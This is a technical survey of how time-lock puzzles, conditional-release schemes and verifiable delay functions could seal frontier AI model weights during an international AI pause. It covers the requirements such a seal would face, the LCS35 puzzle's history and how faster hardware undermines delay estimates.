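# Time-lock and conditional-release cryptography for sealed AI model weights

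## Sealed weights and the end terms of a pause

Time-lock and conditional-release cryptography encrypt a message so that nobody can read it until some time has passed or some event has occurred. The cryptographer Timothy May raised the idea on a mailing list in 1993, according to *Time-lock encryption*, an online survey of the field. Researchers have since considered using it for sealed auction bids, embargoed documents and delayed payments. It could also be used in an AI pause, in which developers or governments agree to stop building more powerful systems for a while. A developer that already has a finished model when the pause begins could encrypt the model's weights until a time or event specified in the agreement.

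The developer would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers (up to trillions of them) that training has adjusted and that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run it. A seal here means the encrypted weights together with the rule by which their key becomes available. The end terms are the dates, findings or decisions that must occur under the pause agreement before anyone may use the model again.

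### Why keep the model at all

Deleting the weights would be simpler than sealing them, but developers have reasons to keep them. *Proof of retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that storing a multi-terabyte model costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with redundant copies, which is well under 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. Most proposed pauses are also meant to end, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. *Coordinated Pausing*, for example, describes an earlier scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and the last step is to resume that work. A developer that expects to resume has little reason to delete the paused model. *Proof of retention* also notes that Anthropic pledged in November 2025 not to delete any model it has released for at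 least as long as the company exists, so an agreement that required deletion would force it to break that pledge.

There is a serious case for destroying the weights of strong models rather than sealing them. *AI breakout time*, an essay of September 2026, takes its central idea from the old nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Breakout time is how long a well-funded defector would need to get from the permitted level of AI to a gravely dangerous one. Existing models help researchers build their successors, so every strong model that still exists shortens breakout time. The essay calls for a breakout time of two to three years and leans towards destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Mythos/Fable 5.1, but it admits that destruction would set everyone back only as far as the best openly available models.

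A seal would fall between the two. While it holds, a defector cannot use the model to write code or plan experiments, so breakout time should be about the same as after deletion. If the seal fails, breakout time shortens immediately.

### Why a promise may not be enough

The developer could also just promise not to use the model, but running a model is much easier to hide than training one. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that developers typically train on thousands of chips, whereas around ten were enough to run some of the best models of the time. A later draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would forbid anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a common Nvidia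 AI chip) outside monitored facilities, and ten chips would fall under that limit. The models of late 2026 may need more chips to run, but training still takes far more.

The draft treaty focuses on preventing training. It also says that once somebody has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, governance has to control use as well, which requires more invasive measures. It predicts that China and the United States will each assume the other is hiding chips. They would have even more reason to suspect each other of secretly running a stored model, since a strong model that does research for its owner is very valuable and may leave no trace outside the building. A seal is an attempt to make the owner unable to run the model, so that the other side doesn't have to rely on a promise.

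### Encryption, signatures and hashes

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can unscramble it. Ordinary encryption uses the same key to scramble and unscramble. A 256-bit key is one of 2^256 possible numbers, about 10^77. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need on the order of 10^51 years to try them all, so an attacker has to steal the key or find a flaw in the method.

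Public-key encryption uses a matched pair of keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, which the owner publishes, but only the private key, which the owner keeps, can unlock it. Digital signatures also use a key pair. The owner signs a statement with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the statement since. A treaty body could sign the sentence "A may open its model", and a machine could verify it without human involvement.

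A hash function condenses a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file, and nobody can in practice find a second file that matches. If a developer publishes the hash of its encrypted weights on the first day of a pause, anyone with access to the file can confirm years later that it is the same one. (The match does not show that the file ever held a real model.)

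The developer encrypts the weights in the ordinary way under a random 256-bit data key and then seals only that key. The locks in later sections, some of which involve slow or delicate mathematics, therefore act only on the key, which is 32 bytes long whatever the size of the model. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, and encrypting it takes 33 minutes at a gigabyte a second, a modest rate for a modern processor.

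In 2010 WikiLeaks released a 1.4-gigabyte encrypted "insurance file", which thousands of people downloaded but could not read without a key that, most observers assumed, a few supporters held. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes something similar for language models, a file format that encrypts the weights on the assumption that an adversary can copy and inspect the whole file but lacks the keys. A separate service holds the keys, and the design assumes that this service is trustworthy. That may be reasonable for a company protecting its product, but in a pause the main question is whether anyone can trust whatever holds the key.

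### Two rivals, three years

Suppose two rivals, A and B, which might be companies or states, each have one finished frontier model on the day a pause begins. Each encrypts its weights under a data key, seals that key for three years, and destroys every unencrypted copy of the weights. (Whether the other side can ever be sure of the destruction is a separate, hard problem.) Their agreement also has three clauses about what happens next. Both sides may unseal their models early if an agreed safety finding is made. If it is not, they may extend the three years. Either side may also ask to use its model in an emergency, for instance if a country outside the agreement is about to overtake them both.

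A seal that served this agreement would have to meet four requirements.

1. **No early opening.** A must be unable to read its own weights before the terms allow it, even with a large budget and the help of its government. This requirement protects B, and it is stricter than ordinary security, where the owner of the data is not the adversary.
2. **Assured opening when the terms are met.** This one protects A. A key that somebody loses, or that a hostile committee withholds, turns the seal into a deletion that A never agreed to. Timing matters too: if A's model opens four months before B's, B has lost four months of a race.
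3. **Opening only to the right party.** Some seals open to everybody at once. If A's data key becomes public and B has a copy of the encrypted file, B gets A's model. Standard tools offer a remedy. A first encrypts the data key with its own public key and seals the result, so that what emerges after three years is still locked to everyone except A. The price is a private key that A has to keep safe, and thieves have to fail to steal, for the whole period.
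4. **Room to change the terms.** Three years is a guess about the future. Finke expects signatories to want a plausible way out in case their view of the risks changes, and thinks them likelier to violate an agreement that leaves them too little of their sovereignty.

These requirements conflict. Whoever controls an emergency route can use it to open the seal early. Lengthening a seal is also much harder than shortening one. To shorten it, the parties add a second way to reach the same 32-byte key, without having to change the weights. To lengthen it, they must remove an existing way to reach the key, and if that is a puzzle or a ciphertext of which A has a copy, no later agreement removes it from A's disks. Keyholders, the people, institutions or machines that hold a key or part of one, can extend a seal by doing nothing. But they can also refuse forever, or hand over the key in the first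 week. The WikiLeaks file had this weakness. *Time-lock encryption* notes that any disaffected supporter could have leaked the key, and a sole supporter could have lost it.

If a seal opens automatically, the parties also have to agree on any extension of the pause before it opens. The five-year extension of New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire. Diplomats can work that close to a deadline because a treaty does nothing on its own when talks run late, whereas an automatic seal would continue to open during the talks.

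### Release by date, by condition and by decision

The clauses in the example call for three different kinds of release.

Release on a fixed date is the easiest end term for a treaty. Finke rates it high on verifiability, since anyone can check the date, and low on accuracy, since the danger may be no smaller when the date arrives. Encryption is harder to tie to a date, because a ciphertext has no way to check the time. *Time-lock encryption* considers locking a file with information that will become public later, such as next year's stock prices, and explains that this fails because nobody can encrypt today with a number that nobody yet knows. There are two substitutes. One is a time-lock puzzle, an encryption that anyone can open, but only by working through a set number of computing steps in sequence, so extra computers do not help. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) remarks that most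 software versions would be better called "step-lock" puzzles, because they fix the number of steps, while the time depends on the speed of the hardware. The other substitute is an agent that keeps time and publishes a key at the set moment, which already works for small secrets. Bittensor's *Timelock*, a tool from a blockchain network, ties data to a future signature from drand, a public service that issues one every three seconds. As long as the servers behind drand do not collude, not even the person who encrypted the data can open it sooner.

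Conditional release makes the key available once a specified condition is met, such as a proof being found, a test returning a certain result, or a particular body signing a particular statement. Cryptography handles these conditions well when a machine can check them, but a machine can seldom check the ones that matter most in a pause. For example, MIRI's draft treaty suggests, among other conditions for ending the pause, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligent AI work. No program can check for a consensus, so in practice a panel would have to sign a declaration that it exists, and that signature would trigger the key's release.

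Release by condition is then close to release by decision, in which the keyholders agree at the time to open the weights. The difference is that under a condition the parties fix the criteria in advance and signers certify that they have been met, so a false certificate is a breach that others can point to, whereas under a decision the keyholders may agree or refuse for any reason. Emergency release almost has to be by decision, because nobody can list all emergencies beforehand, and the record of emergency clauses in treaties is not encouraging. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 under a clause about extraordinary events, and many other parties still do not recognise the withdrawal. If A alone can declare an emergency, its model is hardly sealed, but if B has to consent, A may not get the model when it needs it most.

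### The nearest published proposals

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes "model locking" among the mechanisms of a global "pause button". This is the closest thing to a seal in the literature on pausing AI. AI chips would encrypt a model's weights during training. Researchers could keep training and testing the model on those chips, but they would need a decryption key from an oversight body to deploy it or move it elsewhere. That body, which might be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a consortium of safety evaluators, would first assess the model's risks. In a more elaborate version, several parties would have to authorise the release jointly. The proposal cites Scher and Thiergart's estimate that the research would take one to five years.

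This is release by decision. It easily meets the fourth requirement, since the oversight body can change its mind until it issues the key, but it falls short on the first. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that model locking does not stop the developer from misusing the model internally. A could run its locked model for three years in its own building, on its own authorised chips, which is what B fears. Audits would not obviously help, because they are best placed to catch an unauthorised release.

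Much of the related work has the same gap, understandably, because it is meant to stop thieves or unlicensed users. Scher and Thiergart describe encrypting weights with the public keys of particular chips, so that only those chips can run the model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists hardware-specific models as a safeguard in case weights leak. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips encrypt weights before anyone can move them off the device. All of these measures restrict where a model can run, but the owner may well have access to the permitted hardware.

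Two ideas come closer to locking out the owner. Scher and Thiergart suggest splitting a model so that one party holds most of it and an internationally monitored data centre holds a small but crucial part, such as a single layer. Neither can run it alone, but they acknowledge that the owner might train a replacement for the missing layer. Withholding a data key avoids this weakness, because nobody can approximate a key from the encrypted data. The other idea comes from *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), which is Al Ramiah and colleagues' source for model locking. Secure processors attached to AI chips could prevent weights from leaving a cluster, being deployed or even being trained further until another party had sent a signed confirmation. The paper proposes this to make developers share test results with a regulator, but the same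 design requires a trustworthy clock, rules that depend on dates, and updates that take effect only when enough of the authorised parties have signed. In principle, these features could express every clause of the agreement between A and B. No existing version of the hardware could resist attack by a state, and Petrie and colleagues expect the research to take several years.

As of December 2026, no published design appears to put a frontier model's weights behind a time-lock puzzle. The two literatures do overlap in places. For example, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) cites the 1996 paper in which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced such puzzles, but it is about measuring the behaviour of chips. What a puzzle would do for A and B therefore has to be inferred from cryptographic work done for other purposes, mostly with much less at stake.

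## Time-lock puzzles and how well they keep calendar time

The simplest timer is a weak key. Suppose A encrypts its data key under a second key, short enough for a computer to find by trying every possibility, and then deletes the second key. On average, a computer finds the key after trying half the possibilities. If it tries a billion keys a second and A wants the search to take three years on average, there must be about 1.9 × 10^17 possible keys, so the second key should be 57 or 58 bits long.

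Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) describe and reject this method in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*. A thousand computers can each search a thousandth of the list, which cuts the average search from three years to about 26 hours. The duration also depends on luck, since the right key could be anywhere on a list that takes one computer six years to search. With one computer searching, the seal has a 1 in 72 chance of opening in its first month and a 1 in 6 chance of staying shut for more than five years.

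*Time-lock encryption* discusses locking the file under a hundred short keys, a partial fix that lets good and bad luck in guessing them average out. This makes the total time fairly predictable for one machine, but a thousand machines, which A and B can both afford, still finish a thousand times sooner.

### Repeated squaring

Rivest and colleagues wanted a calculation that could not be split among computers, so they chose repeated squaring. The solver squares a number, divides the result by a large number n and keeps the remainder, then does the same with the remainder, and so on. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a second computer cannot work on later squarings in the meantime.

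To seal its data key K for T seconds, A would take these steps ("mod n" means the remainder after division by n):

1. Choose two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and multiply them to get n = pq. Also compute φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1).
2. Estimate S, the number of squarings mod n that a solver can do per second, and set t = TS.
3. Choose a random starting number a, and compute b = a^(2^t) mod n, which is what anyone gets by squaring a t times.
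4. Mask the data key by adding b to it: C = K + b mod n.
5. Store n, a, t and C with the encrypted weights, and erase everything else, including p and q.

The solver starts from a, does t squarings to reach b, and subtracts b from C to get K.

Without φ(n), step 3 would take A as long as it takes the solver. The powers of a mod n repeat in a cycle, and moving φ(n) steps along it always leads back to the same value. A can therefore divide the enormous exponent 2^t by φ(n), keep only the remainder e, and compute a^e mod n instead. However large t is, e never has more digits than n.

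Jane Street, a trading firm whose engineers have worked on fast squaring, reproduces a toy example from one of Rivest's own puzzles. Take n = 11 × 23 = 253, a = 2 and t = 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and finally 71. (The third result is 3 because 16 squared is 256, which is 3 more than 253.)

The maker knows that φ(n) = 10 × 22 = 220. The exponent is 2^10 = 1,024 = 4 × 220 + 144, so the maker only needs 2^144 mod 253. This is the product of 2^128 and 2^16, which are 36 and 9 mod 253, and 36 × 9 = 324 reduces to 71. If the secret key were 100, the maker would publish 171, and the solver would subtract 71 to recover the key.

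The maker saves almost no work here, since computing 2^144 still takes seven squarings and a multiplication. With a 2,048-bit n, the maker needs about 3,000 multiplications whether the seal is meant to last a day or a century, while the solver of a long puzzle needs trillions. A desktop computer can do the maker's share in a few thousandths of a second.

A solver who knew φ(n) could take the same shortcut, but Rivest and colleagues note that finding φ(n) from n is provably as hard as factoring n. A small n such as 253 is easy to factor, but a 2,048-bit n has to resist factoring, including by quantum computers and AI, for as long as the seal is meant to last.

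*Scalable Time-Lock Puzzles* (Abadi, Grigor and colleagues, 2025) gives the modern definition of security. An attacker picks two messages, and somebody hides one of them in a puzzle. The puzzle is secure if an attacker who works on it for less than the set time, even with very many parallel processors, can guess which message is inside at most negligibly better than a coin toss. The squaring puzzle meets this definition if factoring is hard, the ordinary encryption around the message is sound, and nobody can do a long run of squarings much faster by using many processors.

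That last condition is an assumption. Rivest and colleagues wrote only that they knew of no obvious way to parallelise the work to any large degree. They acknowledged that a chip might do parts of a single squaring in parallel, and later hardware gained much of its speed that way. The definition also measures time using S, the solver's speed, which A has to guess at the start for machines that may not exist yet.

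### What A would have to erase

The primes p and q are a trapdoor, secret information that lets its holder skip the sequential steps. If A keeps either prime, it can divide n by that prime to get the other and open its own seal in milliseconds. A 1,024-bit prime takes up 128 bytes. A could instead keep φ(n), the mask b or the data key. B cannot check whether A has erased all of these.

This hardly matters for most of the uses that Rivest and colleagues had in mind. A bidder already knows the sealed bid, and a diarist knows what is in the diary, so the puzzle only has to keep other people out. In a pause, it has to keep out its own maker, and the 1996 construction does that only if the maker follows the instruction to erase.

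A puzzle based on hashing needs no secret primes. *Time-lock encryption* proposes hashing a random number, hashing the result, and so on for a month, then using the last hash as a key. With 36 processors, A could run 36 such chains in parallel in one month, then encrypt the starting number of each chain after the first with the last hash of the one before. Anyone else would have to run the chains in order, which would take 36 months. But A has seen the final key and could have kept a copy. The maker also has to do as much work as the solver. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* cites a theorem that, in an idealised model of hashing, no puzzle can take longer to solve with parallel machines than the total work that went into making it.

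A neutral third party could make the puzzle, but then both sides would have to trust that party. Cryptographers can also generate n so that nobody ever knows its factors, but the maker then loses the shortcut.

Rivals A and B could also apply existing tools to lock each other's files. A encrypts its weights under its own data key. B encrypts the result again and seals the second key in a puzzle whose factors only B has ever known. B can use this trapdoor to remove the outer layer early, but the file underneath is still encrypted under A's key. A cannot remove the outer layer until somebody solves the puzzle. A could cheat by keeping a copy of the file from before B's encryption, but it could also keep the plain weights, so every seal already has to deal with hidden copies.

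B could cheat too, by sealing a useless number so that A's model never opens. Abadi and colleagues cite puzzle schemes in which the maker proves that the solver will recover the right answer, without revealing it. B would have to supply such a proof, and A would also need to know that the sealed key opens the outer layer.

### A clock that somebody has to run

A time-lock puzzle gets closer to opening only while a computer is working on it. Rivest and colleagues give the example of a ten-year puzzle that nobody starts solving for five years. It opens about fifteen years after it was sealed, or slightly sooner if computers have improved. To get its model back after three years, A has to start a computer on the puzzle on the first day of the pause and keep it running throughout.

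The machine must also avoid errors, because one wrong squaring makes every later result wrong. *Time-lock encryption* describes a check that Rivest credits to Shamir. The solver picks a small prime c, about 50 bits long, and does all the squarings mod c × n instead of mod n. At any point it can reduce its current number mod c and compare that with the correct value, which it can compute quickly because it knows c is prime. If the two differ, the solver goes back to the last result that passed the check. Each result is only a few hundred bytes, so the solver can save it and continue on another machine after a breakdown.

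A pause is hard to extend because a machine must keep running throughout it to solve the puzzle. If A and B agree in month 30 to add two years, A's machine is already six months from solving the puzzle. A could promise to switch it off, but a second machine would be even easier to hide than a running model, since it can be a single chip. The original agreement could not have banned solving the puzzle, because A would then have had no assurance of getting its model back on time.

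Rivest and colleagues thought puzzles might suit delays of under a month. When timing had to be precise, they recommended trusted agents, who hold secrets and publish them on schedule. A three-year seal is about 36 times as long as a one-month delay.

### Thieves can solve it too

Anyone with a copy of the puzzle can solve it. A thief who takes A's encrypted weights on the first day, together with the few hundred bytes of n, a, t and C, can decrypt the model after the delay without coming back or stealing a key. The thief is not bound by the terms of the pause, so if the parties agree to extend it, the stolen copy can still be opened on the old schedule. The thieves most able to copy several terabytes from a guarded company are probably intelligence services, which may also have faster chips than A and so could have the model running before A does.

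This is a strong objection to a bare puzzle. Deleting the weights would leave nothing to steal, and if the seal had keyholders, a thief would also have to rob or corrupt them. A could guard the encrypted file closely, but then the model's security would depend on the guards, as it did before the pause.

A's best option is still to encrypt the data key with its own public key before sealing it. The scheme in which B adds the outer layer has the same effect. A's private key is small enough to keep offline in a vault, so it is easier to protect than a model on thousands of networked machines. But if the private key ever leaks, even years after the pause, every stolen copy of the file becomes readable.

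### The 35-year puzzle

LCS35 is the one long public test of how well these puzzles keep time. Rivest made it in 1999, when MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science buried a time capsule, and intended it to take 35 years to solve. It required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings modulo a 2,048-bit n.

Twenty years later, Rivest explained how he had arrived at that number in a talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. A computer in 1999 could do about 3,000 squarings a second in Java. Based on semiconductor industry forecasts, he assumed that speeds would grow by 22% a year until 2012 and by 7.5% a year after that. Speeds would then rise 13-fold by 2012 and another fivefold by 2034, when the best computer would do about 195,000 squarings a second.

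Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, came across the puzzle in 2015 and solved it on 15 April 2019. He used one core of an ordinary desktop processor, an Intel Core i7-6700, and ran GMP, a free library for arithmetic on very large numbers, instead of Rivest's Java program. *GMP used during 3 and a half years to solve MIT's LCS35* (Åberg, 2019) quotes Fabrot thanking GMP's makers and reporting that the software did all the squarings without a failure.

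A second team, Cryptophage, was only weeks behind. It used a squaring method by Erdinç Öztürk of Sabancı University and an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rewire for a particular task. The team started in mid-March 2019 and finished on 10 May.

Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, gives computing times of three years and three months for Fabrot and two months for Cryptophage. Fabrot's desktop therefore averaged about 777,000 squarings a second. (MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* says three and a half years, which would make it about 720,000.) A participant in the GMP exchange put the FPGA's speed at 70 nanoseconds per squaring, or 14.3 million squarings a second, about 18 times as fast as Fabrot's desktop. At that speed the whole puzzle would take 65 days, which is consistent with the two months Rivest gives.

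If A had set a three-year seal in 2019 based on the speed of Fabrot's desktop, it would have chosen about 73.6 trillion squarings, slightly fewer than in LCS35. The FPGA would have opened that seal in 60 days. Jane Street reports that a suitable $5,000 FPGA card rents for less than $3 an hour on Amazon's cloud, and estimates that one of its engineers' designs, scaled up to fill the card, could have solved LCS35 in slightly over two months. At $3 an hour, opening the three-year seal would cost about $4,300.

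Rivest's forecast was further off than the dates suggest. LCS35 was opened after 20 years instead of 35, but apparently nobody made a serious attempt for most of that time. Once Fabrot started, the 35-year computation took a little over three years on a home computer, which was already running at four times the speed Rivest had expected for 2034. Better software and processor design more than made up for clock rates, which never got close to the 10 gigahertz he had expected by 2012. An estimate of S can therefore be far too low even when it overestimates clock rates.

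Secrecy also helped Fabrot. *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle* (WIRED, 2019) reports that he told only very close friends, because anyone with a faster processor could have overtaken him. Rivest had no idea anyone was working on the puzzle. One rival checking on another during a pause would look harder than MIT did, but the machine it was looking for could be as small as a home computer.

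### Faster chips since 2019

Several blockchain organisations planned to use sequential computation in their systems and wanted to know how fast squaring could get. They formed the VDF Alliance and ran a contest for the fastest FPGA design, using 1,024-bit numbers. The first round cut the time per squaring from 50 nanoseconds to 28.6, according to Supranational's *VDF FPGA Competition Round 1 Report* (2019). Jane Street gives 25.2 nanoseconds for the fastest design of the whole contest. *Low-Latency Modular Exponentiation for FPGAs* (Langhammer, Gribok and Pasca, 2022) reports a multiplier with a delay of about 21 nanoseconds for numbers of the same size. FPGAs were still improving, but no longer by large factors.

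A chip built only for squaring could be much faster, although the figures below are projections rather than measurements. *Time-lock encryption* reports that one based on Cryptophage's method might solve LCS35 in about six days, which works out at 6.5 nanoseconds per squaring. Supranational's *Evaluator ASIC Design*, a design page for such a chip, lists its target for 2,048-bit numbers as "2 ns?".

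The table shows how long two seals, each meant to last three years, would last at these speeds. A sets one by the speed of Fabrot's desktop and the other by the 2-nanosecond target.

| Machine | Time per 2,048-bit squaring | Seal set for the desktop opens after | Seal set for the 2 ns chip opens after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrot's desktop | 1,290 ns | 3 years | about 1,900 years |
| Cryptophage's FPGA | 70 ns | 60 days | 105 years |
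| Dedicated chip, six-day estimate | 6.5 ns | 5.5 days | 10 years |
| Dedicated chip, design target | 2 ns | 41 hours | 3 years |

A longer n would not help much. *Low-latency ASIC algorithms of modular squaring of large integers for VDF evaluation* (Mert, Öztürk and Savaş, 2022) describes three circuits in which the longest chain of logic gates grows only with the logarithm of the length of n. Going from 2,048 to 3,072 bits should lengthen that chain by roughly 5%. Mathematicians have also proved only that a circuit for squaring 2,048-bit numbers needs a chain of at least about a dozen gates. A signal can pass through that many in well under a nanosecond, which is far less time than engineers are aiming for.

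Rivest's next puzzle, CSAIL2019, shows how uncertain such estimates still are. It uses a 3,072-bit n and requires 2^56 squarings, about 900 times as many as LCS35. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019) estimates that solving it will take at least 15 years. The transcript of Rivest's talk gives a target of 50 years, but it also garbles the puzzle's other numbers, so the 50 may be an error.

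At Cryptophage's speed the puzzle would take 160 years. To finish in 15 years, a solver has to average 6.6 nanoseconds per squaring, so the estimate appears to depend on somebody building a dedicated chip. A chip that reached 2 nanoseconds would need less than five years. ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019) quotes Rivest's instructions for the laboratory's director to open the new capsule in 2034 if nobody has found the answer by September 2033.

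### Whose speed should the puzzle assume?

In 1996 Rivest and colleagues argued that timing was reasonably controllable because consumer hardware was at most a small constant factor slower than what intelligence agencies had. That is still roughly true of general-purpose processors. Abadi and colleagues timed ten consumer and cloud machines and found that the better ones were similar in speed. But they calculate that an FPGA from the 2019 contest would be about 15 times as fast as the best of them, an Apple M1.

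How much this matters depends on the use. Supranational's *About VDFs* suggests that a blockchain can rely on such delays as long as an attacker is no more than about ten times faster than the general public. In a pause, the same advantage would let an attacker open weights sealed for three years in less than four months.

To keep everyone out for three years, A and B have to set t for the fastest solver in the world, as Abadi and colleagues point out. They can only guess at that speed, and anyone slower finishes late, possibly by decades. If t is set for a 2-nanosecond chip and A has only FPGAs, A has in effect deleted its model. If t is set for FPGAs and B secretly commissions a 2-nanosecond chip, B gets its own model back after about a month. Either company or its government could afford to have such a chip designed.

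The problem of slow solvers is fixable. Abadi and colleagues designed a scheme in which a puzzle's owner pays a helper with faster hardware to solve it. The owner encrypts the message before putting it into the puzzle, so the helper learns nothing about it. A and B could also jointly build the fastest chip they can and run both puzzles on identical copies of it, in a building that both sides monitor. The two models would then open at about the same time. But this wouldn't stop either side from using a faster chip it had built in secret.

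*Time-lock encryption* describes an idea from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, for measuring how fast the best solvers are. Someone publishes a series of puzzles with large cash prizes inside, and the dates on which people claim the prizes show how quickly they can open the puzzles. CSAIL2019 could give similar information without cash prizes, since MIT also accepts answers for smaller numbers of squarings, from 2^28 up to 2^55. A claimed prize proves that a certain speed is possible, but not that nobody is faster, because a government with a secret chip would have good reason not to claim the money.

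Short puzzles reduce the guesswork because, as Abadi and colleagues note, a maker who adds new puzzles to a chain over time can fit each one to the latest hardware. A and B could have a new one-month puzzle every month, close to the length that Rivest and colleagues recommended. The maker could also extend the pause easily by adding more puzzles. But somebody has to hold the data key, or something that leads to it, to put it in the next puzzle. Over three years that person would have 36 chances to hand it over or refuse to reseal it, and the puzzles would add little to what a trustworthy keyholder could do alone.

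### Tying the delay to one chip

*Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* tries to remove the need to guess the solver's speed. It uses a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose responses depend on small manufacturing variations, so no two copies behave alike. The puzzle's maker gives the circuit a randomly chosen input and locks the secret with its response. The solver has to try possible inputs on the same circuit, one after another, until it finds the right one. This is again a brute-force search, but only that circuit can carry it out, and the circuit's response time limits the search speed. To reduce the effect of luck on the total time, the scheme combines many small searches, much as *Time-lock encryption* does with its hundred short keys.

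This would help A and B because a faster squaring chip would be useless, a thief who copied the files would get nothing without the device, and inspectors could watch the device to see whether anyone was solving the puzzle in secret. But if the chip fails during three years of continuous work, A loses its model. A maker who remembers the chosen input can still open the seal at once, so the trapdoor problem remains. Someone also has to look after the chip, and that person can halt the countdown by unplugging it.

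The more serious difficulty is that it may not be possible to build a suitable circuit. An attacker who records enough of a circuit's inputs and responses may be able to train a model that predicts the rest, then run thousands of copies of that model in parallel. The paper describes machine-learning attacks of this kind as especially potent, and designing circuits immune to them as an open problem. The prototype tests only timing and error handling. In a pause, a frontier AI developer would have the most to gain from such an attack.

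## Verifiable delay functions

Only the maker of a time-lock puzzle, who knows the prime factors of n, can quickly check that a solver has done all the squarings correctly. A verifiable delay function (VDF) also takes a set number of sequential steps, but anyone can check the result in a fraction of a second. Cryptographers developed VDFs mainly for public lotteries and blockchains.

Boneh, Bünz and Fisch, in *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions Using Proof of Exponentiation*, define a VDF by three algorithms:

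- **Setup** takes a number of steps T and a security level, and publishes the parameters that everybody will use.
- **Evaluate** takes an input x and, after about T steps, gives an output y and a short proof.
- **Verify** takes x, y and the proof, and accepts or rejects. Its running time depends on the number of digits in T, so it stays short even when T is enormous.

A VDF must be sequential, meaning that nobody can find y in less time than T steps take, even with many parallel processors and a long time to prepare before learning x. The output must also be unique. Each x has one correct y, and nobody can feasibly find a proof that makes Verify accept a different one.

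### Why a VDF cannot seal weights

Unlike a time-lock puzzle, a VDF does not hide a message. In a time-lock puzzle, A masks its data key with a number that it can compute quickly because it knows the trapdoor. Nobody is supposed to know a trapdoor for a VDF, so to lock its data key under the output y, A would have to do all T steps itself, and it would then know y before the seal began.

*On Verifiable Delay Functions from Time-Lock Puzzles* (Abusalah, Azari and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn a time-lock puzzle into a limited kind of VDF, which is secure only if attackers have not had time to study the public parameters in advance. The construction requires indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but its workings stay hidden, and nobody can yet do this in practice.

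What a VDF can provide is evidence that somebody did T sequential steps after the input became known.

### From steps to elapsed time

If the fastest machine in the world does ρ steps per second, T steps take at least T/ρ seconds. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova (2026), in *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency*, stress that ρ has to come from measurements and guesses about hardware, not from cryptography. They timed a small VDF with 512-bit parameters on an Apple M4 computer. A million steps took 7.0 seconds, or about 142,000 steps a second, while checking the result took 12 milliseconds. They warn that this rate cannot be used to estimate the speed of specialised chips.

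Some designers allow for faster attackers with a safety factor, the ratio of an attacker's speed to that of an honest user with commercial hardware. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) gives 10 as a reasonable estimate, based on records for overclocked processors. That looks low for a pause, because an FPGA solved LCS35 more than 10 times as fast as Fabrot's desktop did.

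The input also has to be fresh. Suppose x is the hash of a safety report. A could write the report in January, run the VDF until June, and then publish the report and the proof together as if it had just started the computation. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova point out that a timestamp on the result does not help, since it records when A published the proof, not when the computation began. They propose hashing the report together with a newly released random number that nobody could have predicted. The evidence then depends on the number's issuer keeping it secret until release, because a party that learns it early can start early.

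Yesmukhanov and Tlessova designed their protocol to show that somebody answered a challenge faster than a stated class of machines could, but the same inequality gives a minimum waiting time. They also prove that nobody can tell from a VDF result who computed it. This hardly matters for a waiting period, because the time passes no matter who runs the machine.

### Wesolowski's proof

The two designs that Boneh and colleagues survey use the same repeated squaring as a time-lock puzzle. The evaluator hashes x to get a starting number g, squares it T times and obtains y = g^(2^T) mod n. Wesolowski (2018), in *Efficient verifiable delay functions*, found a way to check y without repeating the squarings:

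1. The prover sends y to the verifier.
2. The verifier picks a large prime L at random and sends it to the prover.
3. The prover divides 2^T by L, which gives a whole number q and a remainder r, and sends the proof π = g^q mod n.
4. The verifier works out r = 2^T mod L, which is quick, and accepts if π^L × g^r mod n equals y.

An honest proof passes because raising g^q to the power L and multiplying by g^r gives g^(qL + r), and qL + r is 2^T.

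The toy example in the previous section used n = 253, g = 2 and T = 10, and gave y = 71. Suppose the verifier picks L = 7. Since 2^10 = 1,024 = 146 × 7 + 2, the prover sends 2^146 mod 253, which is 31. The verifier computes the remainder, 2, and 31^7 mod 253, which is 81. Then 81 × 2^2 = 324, which reduces to 71 mod 253. This matches y, so the verifier accepts.

For a realistic T, the prover cannot write q down. With 10^16 squarings, 2^T would fill more than a petabyte. Boneh and colleagues describe how the prover can instead do the long division one binary digit at a time, building up π as it goes. Computing π this way takes roughly as long as the VDF itself, but the prover can split the work, so 100 processors would add only about 1% to the total time.

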